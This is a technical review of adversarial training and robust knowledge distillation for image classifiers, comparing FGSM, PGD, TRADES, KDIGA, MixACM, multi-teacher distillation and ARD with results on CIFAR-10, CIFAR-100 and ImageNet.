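Giving adversarial examples a 4% share of the loss was enough for most of the gain. That share is suspiciously small, and the result probably reflects how easily a network learns to handle a one-step attack more than it reflects the right ratio for a robust teacher.

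### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM examples instead, the network's accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8, even though an attack should never raise accuracy.

Training on FGSM examples can cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the pattern it adds to a photograph of a cat depends on the label "cat". One step of FGSM is a simple and predictable transformation, so a network that trains on thousands of these patterns can learn to read the label from them and use it to classify FGSM examples at test time.

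The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. With the least-likely-class attack, for example, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues also went back to the 2014 MNIST network and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed this before because FGSM caused many more errors than that.

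Another remedy is to run FGSM on the label that the network predicts. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, giving the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. On ImageNet, however, Kurakin and colleagues found that training on predicted-label examples raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8 only from 37.9% to 40.9%. Training on examples aimed at a random class or the least likely class raised it to about 76%.

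### Why one-step training can mislead

Label leaking cannot fully explain false robustness, because the network in the first table was trained on an attack that does not leak labels and still scored 3.0% against the multi-step version. A one-step attack produces a single altered image from each clean one. Training lowers the loss at that point but does not directly lower it in the rest of the region within the budget, where a multi-step attack searches.

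Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when the perturbation budget ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, ran into the same problem on CIFAR-10 when they reproduced the mixed loss with FGSM, and switched to PGD examples.

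Even a network with no defense can look partly robust under FGSM. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) report that a ResNet18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had 21.11% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but 0.00% under PGD-20. The early FGSM results are therefore mainly of historical interest, and anyone choosing a teacher needs to know its accuracy under a multi-step attack and the results of the usual tests for gradient masking.

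### Training on PGD examples alone

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term and trained only on the strongest examples they could find:

```
min over θ of  average over (x, y) of  [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images it finds. If the inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it, but PGD only approximates that maximum. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

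Clean images do not appear in the formula, but they still have some influence because the unmodified image is one of the allowed choices (δ = 0). Its loss therefore cannot exceed the maximum loss that training minimizes. Clean accuracy still fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training, but the network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 and showed no sign of the collapse that Kurakin and colleagues saw.

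Their experiments also support Kurakin and colleagues' guess about size. Small MNIST networks that learned well from clean images learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and gave every image the same class. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves. This is one reason to distil, because a large teacher can learn such a boundary directly, while a small student may need help. The large teacher is slow to train, though. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

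### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues brought back the clean term in a different form. They first split robust error into natural error, the share of clean images that the network gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, natural error was 12.7% and boundary error was at least 41.5%, the share that PGD-20 found. Together these are the 54.2% of test images on which the network failed under attack.

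Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

```
min over θ of  average over (x, y) of
    [ CE(y, f(x)) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]
```

Here f(x) is the network's probability vector. The cross-entropy uses only the clean image and its correct label. The KL term measures how far an attack can move the output from the clean output, and β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the KL term's weight.

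The mixed loss requires the correct label on the attacked image, while the second term of TRADES, a KL divergence, requires only that the output stay the same as on the clean image. If the network already classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog and gives the attacked image exactly the same probabilities, the KL term is zero and only the cross-entropy penalizes the mistake. Since the KL term needs no label, it can also use unlabelled images. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the KL divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero.

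Zhang and colleagues used each of the three recipes to train the same large network, a WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10. They tested the resulting models with PGD-20 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and PGD examples mixed | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| PGD examples alone | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
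| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

When the mixture uses PGD examples, training produces real robustness, close to that of PGD-only training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) say in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that an equal mixture typically gives better clean accuracy but worse robustness than adversarial examples alone. In this comparison, the mixture was slightly worse on both.

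The advantage of TRADES may be smaller than it appears in the table. When Hou and Liu ran both methods on a ResNet18, PGD-only training reached 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust accuracy at 8/255, and TRADES with a weight of 2 reached 81.92% and 41.50%. They also cite earlier work in which plain adversarial training matched the trade-offs of newer losses when researchers simply changed the training budget.

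TRADES is still a common choice for training teachers. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, report that distillation studies typically use either large networks trained with methods such as TRADES or publicly available robust models. *SORA* (2026) uses TRADES as a baseline, with the originally recommended β = 6 and ten PGD steps to generate adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead trains toy models with the equal mixture from 2014 (α = 0.5).

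### Moving the balance

Suppose a network can tell cats from dogs by fur texture or ear shape. Texture gives the right answer for 95% of clean images, but an attacker can always reverse it within the perturbation budget. Ear shape is right for only 80% of images, but the attacker cannot change it. If the clean part of the mixed loss has weight α, texture is right for 0.95α of the training data by weight, while ear shape is right for 80% regardless of α.

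With α = 0.6, texture is right only 57% of the time. The network does best to follow ear shape when the two disagree, and its accuracy is 80% on clean and attacked images alike. With α = 0.9, texture is right 85.5% of the time, so the network follows texture and scores 95% on clean images and 0% under attack. The switch comes at α = 0.84. (Below about 0.2, a network facing this unchanging attack would do best to read texture backwards, which is label leaking in miniature.)

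A real network uses many cues of varying reliability, so the balance shifts gradually. Zhang and colleagues measured this shift for TRADES with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Raising β lowers the relative weight of the clean term.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

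Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robustness by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost, and raising it from 1 to 5 increased robustness by about one point for each point lost. The low end of the range may be unreliable, because Hou and Liu's ResNet18 with a TRADES weight of 0.2 had similar clean accuracy (91.49%) but only 3.31% robust accuracy, far below the 37.71% in the table.

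Drawing the budget at random, as Kurakin and colleagues did, also makes training gentler. In Hou and Liu's experiments, PGD training with uniformly drawn budgets gave 87.59% accuracy on clean examples and 39.21% at a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with training at 8/255 throughout, while accuracy at 8/255 was 3.9 points lower. In their own method, Hou and Liu gave extra probability to a budget of zero, which leaves the example clean.

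*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) tested mixing ratios directly on a language model, fine-tuning ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) on five mixtures that ranged from 90% clean and 10% adversarial examples to an even split. With the 80–20 mixture, which worked best, the model answered 66.57% of attacked questions exactly right, 12.58 points above the baseline, and 62.85% of clean ones. The 90–10 mixture improved accuracy on attacked questions by 10.79 points and kept clean accuracy slightly higher, at 63.54%. Performance collapsed above 20% adversarial data, which the paper tentatively attributes to the model's small size.

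The 80–20 ratio is weak guidance for an image teacher because the attack, AddSent, inserts a misleading sentence into the passage instead of slightly changing every pixel. The best model also scored higher on attacked questions than on clean ones, perhaps because the two test sets differ in difficulty. But the model may also have learned to recognize the inserted sentences, much as Kurakin and colleagues' network learned to recognize FGSM patterns.

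Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example where it is, using points on a line whose correct label alternates every ε, so that a perturbation of at most ε can always reach a point with the other label. A perfect classifier then has 0% natural error and 100% robust error, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% of each. The example proves that a conflict can exist, but a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are very unlikely to be within 8/255 of each other at every pixel.

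*Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness one of the most important flaws of adversarial training, but cites theoretical work suggesting it may not be inherent. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found that, in practice, the robust models still had substantially lower clean accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models it covers have 82 to 94% clean accuracy and 27 to 64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

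### What each recipe does to the soft labels

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that a variety of adversarially trained models were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean images. The soft labels from adversarially trained models should therefore show more of the similarities between classes, even without a raised temperature.

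This is compatible with the claim by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial training enforces high confidence on attacked images. In PGD-only training, the target for every attacked image is a hard label, so the loss always pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. But the attack finds the point in the region where that probability is lowest, and a network of limited size cannot raise it to 1 everywhere.

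The mixed loss also uses hard labels, and its clean term pushes the network towards certainty on clean images. In the example of the two cues, suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the cues err independently. When both cues point to "cat" in a clean image, the best probability for "cat" is 84% at α = 0.6 and 93% at α = 0.8. For an attacked cat whose ears still look like a cat's, it is 75% at α = 0.6 and 56% at α = 0.8. A larger clean weight brings the soft labels for clean images closer to hard labels and makes those for attacked images less certain. Training on the one-step mixture can also leave a network confident when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues' trained network had an average confidence of 81.4% on the FGSM examples it misclassified.

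TRADES can lower confidence on clean images directly, because the network can shrink the KL term by moving its clean output towards its attacked output. Suppose that, under attack, the best it can do for a cat is 60% cat and 40% dog. Two possible outputs for the clean image give these losses:

| Clean output (cat, dog) | Cross-entropy | KL | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.05 |
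| 75%, 25% | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

The confident answer has the lower loss at β = 0.5, but the cautious one does at the usual β = 6, so a TRADES teacher should give softer labels as β rises. Robust teachers still vary widely in confidence. Lee and Chung found that some of the most robust make poor teachers because their predictions are nearly certain even on images attacked to fool the student.

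## A student distilled on clean images only

Distilling from a robust teacher takes the least computation when the student trains only on clean images, using the teacher's soft labels. If the student is also robust to attacks, one slow adversarial training run could produce any number of small robust networks.

Goldblum and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 teacher trained against PGD. The students learned from soft labels alone. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

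| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| ResNet18 student of the ordinary network | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18 student of the adversarially trained network | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| MobileNetV2 student of the adversarially trained network | 76.86% | 38.21% |

MobileNetV2, a small network meant for devices such as phones, has about a fifth of the teacher's parameters. It kept 86% of the teacher's robust accuracy.

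The first four rows compare adversarial training and distillation, each used alone, with the two combined, on one architecture and at one budget. All of the robustness comes from adversarial training. Distillation alone adds none, and distillation after adversarial training lowers it by four points. Distillation does produce a smaller network with a much shorter training run. A MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained directly against PGD had higher clean and robust accuracy (80.50% and 46.90%), but training it took 41 hours on one graphics card. Clean-only distillation onto the same network took about five hours, not counting the teacher's training.

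The 0.0% in the third row is probably because this teacher was trained without a raised temperature. Its logits are of normal size, so a student that matches its outputs at T = 30 learns normal logits too, and PGD has a usable gradient. Defensive distillation, which does raise the teacher's temperature, stopped gradient attacks, though only by masking the gradient.

### Teachers that pass on little

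The result depends heavily on the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, which has 20 times as many parameters as the MobileNetV2 student.

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
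| WideResNet, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| WideResNet, PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 59.90% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

In the second row, the student's clean accuracy is eight points above its teacher's, although it learned only from the teacher's outputs. That makes sense if the large teacher had nearly memorised the training images. Its soft labels would then be almost the same as the correct hard labels, and the student would in effect have been trained normally. A TRADES teacher should give softer labels, and its student did keep more robustness.

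The failure on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, looks different because the student barely learned the task. Giving the correct hard labels 5% of the weight in the loss raised its clean accuracy to 75.94%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

Hard labels caused a similar loss of robustness in the successful pair on CIFAR-10. Giving them a 1% weight in the loss lowered the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%. A 5% weight lowered it to 9.65% and a 50% weight to 2.73%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to about 92%. Ordinary distillation usually includes some hard-label loss, so anyone who adds a robust teacher to a standard recipe without changing this weight could lose most of the benefit.

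### Results at several budgets

No study of image classifiers seems to have compared an undefended network, mixed adversarial training, defensive distillation and the two defenses combined at several perturbation budgets. Testing at only one budget is a limitation because the ranking of two defenses can change with the budget, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found.

Two studies come fairly close. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested adversarial training and defensive distillation separately, and each with an ensemble of networks, but never combined the two defenses. Adversarial training made the ensemble more robust, but distillation showed no such tendency. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (2023) compared an undefended network with one distilled at T = 100, at eight perturbation sizes from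 0.007 to 0.3, and concluded that the distilled network was robust. The comparison used only FGSM, which defensive distillation can stop without making the network harder to fool with other attacks.

The best figures by perturbation budget come from *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021). They distilled a TRADES WideResNet into a MobileNetV2 on clean CIFAR-10 images, weighting soft and hard labels equally, and attacked the student with PGD-20.

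| Budget | Undefended MobileNetV2 | Distilled MobileNetV2 | TRADES teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.82% | 92.56% | 84.92% |
| 1/255 | 7.43% | 42.74% | 82.36% |
| 2/255 | 1.11% | 24.63% | 79.35% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 12.55% | 72.28% |
| 6/255 | 0.00% | 8.56% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 5.97% | 56.68% |

The student's robust accuracy was 35 points higher than the undefended network's at 1/255 but only six points higher at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was no lower. Even at 1/255, it had about half its teacher's robust accuracy. The large weight on hard labels probably explains part of the shortfall, since a student that Goldblum and colleagues distilled from a TRADES WideResNet without hard labels had 21.69% robust accuracy at 8/255.

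On ImageNet, almost no robustness transferred. The teacher was a ResNet50 trained against attacks of up to 4/255, and the student was a ResNet18. At an attack budget of 0.003, which is less than 1/255, robust accuracy was 59.4% for the teacher, 1.5% for the student, and 2.0% for an undefended ResNet18.

### How clean images can carry robustness

A student can become robust without seeing an attack if copying its teacher rewards the use of robust features. In the earlier example, a network can tell cats from dogs by fur texture (right for 95% of clean images) or by ear shape (right for 80%). An attacker can reverse only the texture, so a robust teacher uses ear shape. If errors from the two cues are independent, texture agrees with this teacher on 77% of clean images, while ear shape agrees with it on all of them. A student trained to copy the teacher therefore does best by using ear shape,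 whereas one trained on the correct labels does best by using texture.

In this example, the useful information is in the teacher's mistakes. When a cat has dog-like ears, the robust teacher labels it a dog, and the student can learn from that label which cue to follow. A teacher that has memorised its training images labels them all correctly, whichever cue it would use on a new image, so its student goes back to relying on texture. This would explain how a WideResNet could be at least as robust as a ResNet18 but a much worse teacher.

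Training on the teacher's outputs for more inputs also helps the student. Goldblum and colleagues got 32.05% robust accuracy when they trained the student on each image in one fixed form, 35.39% with random horizontal flips, 37.31% with random crops and 38.21% with both. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher raised this only to 38.33% and slowed training greatly.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

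Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the student's output changes near an image, but the distillation loss measures the output only at the image itself. Shao and colleagues write the student as the teacher plus a difference h(x). A student with zero distillation loss has h(x) = 0 at every training image, but the loss does not restrict the gradient of h there, so h can be large enough a short distance away to change the student's prediction.

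The distance need not be large. Suppose that teacher and student both put "cat" 5 logits ahead of "dog" on a clean photograph, and that for the teacher no attack at 8/255 reduces this lead by more than 1. Let the student's lead also depend on h, with an average gradient of 0.1 per pixel value. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can shift h by 0.031 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. The student then answers "dog", although its soft-label loss on the photograph is zero. (A purely linear h could not be zero at all 50,000 training images, but the gradient of a neural network varies from image to image.)

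The remedy of Shao and colleagues is to match the gradients too. Their method, KDIGA, adds a third term to the usual distillation loss:

```
Loss = a · CE(y, q) + b · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T) + c · ‖ ∇x CE(y, q) − ∇x CE(y, p) ‖
```

As before, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The new term compares how the two networks' losses would change if an attacker altered each pixel of the clean image. Computing it takes extra gradient calculations, but the student still trains on clean images only.

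They also prove that a KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher if the student reaches zero loss on every image and both networks are exactly linear throughout the region the attacker can reach. Two linear functions with the same value and gradient at one point are identical, so the student's outputs match the teacher's everywhere in that region.

The proof has two weaknesses. First, zero loss requires zero cross-entropy, so the correct class must have a probability of 1. The loss gradients then vanish, and matching them is meaningless. Second, the proof assumes that if the loss gradients match, the gradients of all the logits match. With two classes, this holds for the difference between the two logits. With ten classes, however, the loss gradient is a single weighted sum of ten logit gradients, and many combinations of those gradients give the same sum.

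Their second result needs no such conditions. If L_s and L_t are the student's and teacher's cross-entropy losses, then for any perturbation δ within the budget ε,

```
| L_s(x + δ) − L_t(x + δ) |  ≤  γ_s + γ_t + L_s(x) + L_t(x) + ε · ‖ ∇x L_s(x) − ∇x L_t(x) ‖
```

Here γ_s and γ_t measure how far each network's loss departs from a straight line within the budget. A student can therefore stay close to its teacher under attack if both losses are nearly linear, both are low on the clean image, and the gradients agree. Shao and colleagues measured the student's side of this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

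| MobileNetV2 | Departure from linearity (γ_s) at 8/255 | Clean loss | Gradient gap | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 21.69 | 0.36 | 4.10 | 0.00% |
| Soft and hard labels | 10.29 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | 4.91 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 17.81% |

Soft labels roughly halved the gradient gap even though the loss had no term for matching gradients, so matching outputs on many clean images constrains the gradients to some extent. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything here. A network can misclassify an image once its loss exceeds 0.69 (a probability below one half for the correct class), and the linearity term alone is 4.91 for the best student.

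KDIGA also improved robustness on ImageNet, but it lowered the ResNet18 student's clean accuracy from 66.3% to 54.2%. At a perturbation budget of 0.003, the student's robust accuracy rose from 1.5% to 37.5% under PGD and was still 31.9% under AutoAttack.

Some of this robustness does not come from the teacher. A vision transformer with ordinary training had 6.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003, while the ResNet18 student distilled from it had 25.0%. A confident teacher has very small loss gradients on its training images. Training the student to match these gradients flattens its loss around those images, which can make it more robust even if the teacher is easy to fool.

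### Matching intermediate features

A student can also copy the teacher's internal activations. A convolutional network processes an image in successive blocks, and each block outputs many channels, each responding to a particular visual pattern. Adversarial examples often activate channels that clean images rarely activate, and adversarial training suppresses these activations. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *MixACM* that a student could learn the robust activation pattern directly.

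Their method takes the largest value in each channel as a measure of how active it is. The list of these values for one block is the activated channel map, a. The student minimises

```
Σ over blocks of  ‖ a_T / ‖a_T‖ − a_S / ‖a_S‖ ‖²
```

where T and S here stand for teacher and student. Dividing by the length of each list means that only the relative activity of the channels counts. The full loss adds soft labels and mixup, which trains the student on weighted blends of two images and their labels. None of the blends involves an attack.

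The ablation on CIFAR-10 is the most informative part. The student is a WideResNet-34-10, and the attack is PGD with 100 steps at 8/255.

| What the student matches | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel maps only | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel maps and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% |
| Channel maps, with mixup | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| Channel maps and soft labels, with mixup | 90.76% | 56.65% |

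Soft labels alone transferred no robustness, even though the student was large. Nearly all of the robustness came from the channel maps, probably because they give the student hundreds of numbers per image, while a soft label gives only ten. Matching only the first layer gave 0.31% robust accuracy and matching only the middle block gave 39.37%, so the student has to copy the teacher at several depths.

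These gains do not seem to come from gradient masking. The full method had 53.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 53.08% for a network of the same architecture trained with TRADES, and its clean accuracy was almost six points higher. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 student with further image augmentation had robust accuracy of 48.44% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 33.63% at 4/255. A fast form of adversarial training reached 43.40% and 31.82%, and it needed a separate network for each budget.

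Awais and colleagues also justify mixup theoretically, showing that the student's loss on blended images is an upper bound on its loss under attack. The theorem covers only two-class problems and fully connected networks, so it explains the design but does not guarantee the results for a ten-class convolutional network.

The method is least useful for very small students, where distillation is most attractive. A student with 47% of the teacher's parameters reached 48.09% robust accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 47.55% the same network reached with adversarial training. With 12% of the parameters, distillation gave 36.95% and adversarial training 48.11%. With 0.2%, they gave 1.15% and 38.85%. The smallest network could learn some robustness from adversarial training but could not reproduce the features of a much larger teacher.

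### Several teachers at once

Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, come closest to the combination as this field usually describes it. They train four copies of a small convolutional network, each on half clean and half adversarial images. The adversarial images come from FGSM for one copy, PGD for another, and FFGSM and RFGSM, two close variants of FGSM, for the other two. The four copies then teach a student of similar size on clean images. The 2025 experiments use MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A workshop version from August 2026, *Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, adds CIFAR-10.

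For each image, the student learns from a weighted average of the teachers' soft labels. If v is the student's vector of logits and z_i the vector of teacher i, the weight of that teacher is

```
w_i = (1 + cos(v, z_i)) / Σ_j (1 + cos(v, z_j))
```

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rule favours the teacher that already agrees with the student, although Ullah and colleagues describe it as favouring the most reliable teacher. It does not use the correct label. Suppose the student gives the cat photograph logits of 2, 4 and 1 for cat, dog and truck. If one teacher gives 8, 4 and 1 and another wrongly gives 4, 8 and 1, the mistaken teacher gets 53% of the weight.

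The rule also adjusts the weights only mildly. With four teachers, each gets between 14% and 40% of the weight as long as every cosine is positive. On CIFAR-10, the rule beat equal weighting by 1.1 to 1.9 points on every test, but this margin is small, and there were no repeated runs to show how much of it is due to chance.

The headline results are far larger. These are the workshop version's CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1:

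| Network | Clean | FGSM | FFGSM | RFGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.72% | 15.82% | 24.91% | 11.73% | 13.08% |
| Student of the FGSM teacher | 83.18% | 82.21% | 46.82% | 44.37% | 47.15% |
| Student of the FFGSM teacher | 81.42% | 36.74% | 81.93% | 40.86% | 43.98% |
| Student of the RFGSM teacher | 81.87% | 40.25% | 44.11% | 80.34% | 43.12% |
| Student of the PGD teacher | 80.95% | 37.06% | 33.44% | 38.57% | 80.78% |
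| Student of all four | 83.91% | 83.80% | 84.47% | 82.12% | 82.76% |

On MNIST, the student distilled from all four teachers had 92.98% accuracy under PGD at 0.1, 90.06% at 0.2 and 89.33% at 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy at 0.3 was still 88.47%.

These figures are not believable measures of robustness. One of the strongest robust teachers that Lee and Chung used, a very large network, has 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The student, a small network trained without adversarial images, has 82.76% under perturbations three times as large. According to the workshop version, hard labels also made up 70% of the student's loss, and a weight of 50% removed nearly all robustness at 8/255 in experiments by Goldblum and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues.

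The table shows that the attacks missed adversarial examples. The student of the PGD teacher had 80.78% accuracy under PGD but 33.44% under FFGSM at the same budget. Its true robust accuracy is at most the lower figure, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples for nearly half of the test images. FFGSM slightly raised the accuracy of the student of all four teachers, from 83.91% to 84.47%, which an attack should never do. PGD left the undefended network with 13.08% accuracy, whereas in other studies a much smaller budget reduces the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to zero.

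Gradient masking could produce some of this, and the evaluation could not have exposed it. All four attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Ullah and colleagues did not run C&W, AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, and they did not raise the perturbation budget until accuracy collapsed.

The students trained only on clean images, so masking does not easily explain why each single-teacher student withstands only the attack its teacher trained on. A fault in the evaluation may be more likely. The 2025 paper describes its attacks as white-box but also mentions testing them on a cloned version of the attacked network, which would be a much weaker test if the clone had different weights. Three of the paper's four single-teacher MNIST students also match their teachers' clean and attacked accuracy to two decimal places. Separately trained networks would almost never match that closely, so some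 of the student rows may repeat the teachers' results.

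## A student attacked during distillation

Clean-only distillation fixes the student's output at the training images but leaves it nearly free a short distance away, which is where an attacker looks. Adversarial distillation deals with this by attacking the student while it learns. The best-known version, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), comes from the same 2019 paper in which Goldblum and colleagues tested clean-only transfer. The procedure for each training image is:

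1. Run the finished teacher on the clean image and keep its soft label.
2. Attack the student. Start from a random point within 8/255 of the image and take ten PGD steps of 2/255, each raising the student's loss against the correct hard label.
3. Run the student on the attacked image and measure how far its output is from the teacher's soft label for the clean image.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce that distance. When the image comes up again, attack it afresh, because the student has changed.

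Let t(x) and s(x) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for image x, with a subscript T when the softmax uses temperature T. The full loss is

```
Loss = α · T² · KL( t_T(x), s_T(x + δ) ) + (1 − α) · CE( y, s_T(x) )

δ = the change within the budget ε that maximises CE( y, s(x + δ) )
```

Papers disagree about which output comes first in the KL divergence, so the comma here stands for either order. The important change from the standard distillation loss is the δ in the first term. The second term protects clean accuracy, though Goldblum and colleagues usually left it out by setting α = 1. They used T = 30 on CIFAR-10, but values from 1 to 50 gave similar results.

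The table shows their results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Training method | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Clean-only distillation | Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| ARD | Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD | Ordinary ResNet18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |
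| Clean-only distillation | TRADES WideResNet | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| ARD | TRADES WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

ARD raised the student's robust accuracy over clean-only distillation by 12 points when the teacher was the adversarially trained ResNet18, and by 29 points when it was the WideResNet, which had passed on little robustness through clean images. ARD also worked on CIFAR-100, where clean-only distillation had failed. With a 7% weight on hard labels, the student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36% and above the 22.80% that the same network reached with adversarial training.

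The teacher in the fourth row had no robustness, yet its student reached 44.61%, so most of ARD's robustness comes from attacking the student. The robust ResNet18 teacher raised that figure by 5.6 points, while the ordinary teacher left the student less robust than one trained without a teacher.

Hard labels do less damage here than in clean-only distillation, but they still raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness. With the WideResNet teacher, a 5% weight on hard labels raised clean accuracy to 84.70% and lowered robust accuracy to 46.28%. A 30% weight gave 90.57% clean accuracy and 25.18% robust accuracy.

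Stronger versions of PGD hardly changed the result. The WideResNet's student kept 49.98% accuracy under 1,000 steps and 50.30% under 20 steps with 100 random restarts. But all the attacks in the paper follow gradients, and ARD's advantage over training without a teacher is less certain under AutoAttack. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ARD with adversarial training on a ResNet18. ARD had higher accuracy under PGD-20 (50.71% versus 49.68%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (45.78% versus 46.63%).

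### How a student can beat its teacher

The MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy of 50.22% is 5.8 points above the 44.46% of its larger ResNet18 teacher. A student can exceed its teacher's robust accuracy because ARD trains it to match the teacher's output on the clean version of each attacked image. If the student matched that output perfectly for every perturbation within the attack budget, its robust accuracy would equal the teacher's clean accuracy, which was 76.54%.

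Soft labels are also easier for the student to match under attack than hard ones. Suppose a small student can give "cat" a probability of at most 55% on an attacked photograph without memorising accidental details of that photograph. With a hard label, the gradient on the cat logit (predicted probability minus target) is −0.45 each time the student trains on the image, and the student can reduce it only by memorising those details. If the teacher's soft label gives "cat" 60%, the gradient is −0.05 and the pressure to memorise nearly disappears.

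This memorisation contributes to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, trained a ResNet18 for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) and tested it with AutoAttack. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 44.73% at its best point to 40.99% at the end. With ARD, it fell only from 49.70% to 48.72%. The teacher must also have avoided robust overfitting. When Lee and Chung distilled a network into a copy of the same architecture, a teacher saved at an early epoch suppressed robust overfitting in the student, while one saved at the end made it worse.

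Distillation explains only part of the 5.8-point gap. The same MobileNetV2, adversarially trained without a teacher, reached 46.90%, which is 2.4 points ahead of the ResNet18. The teacher accounts for the other 3.3 points, and clean accuracy was one point lower with it.

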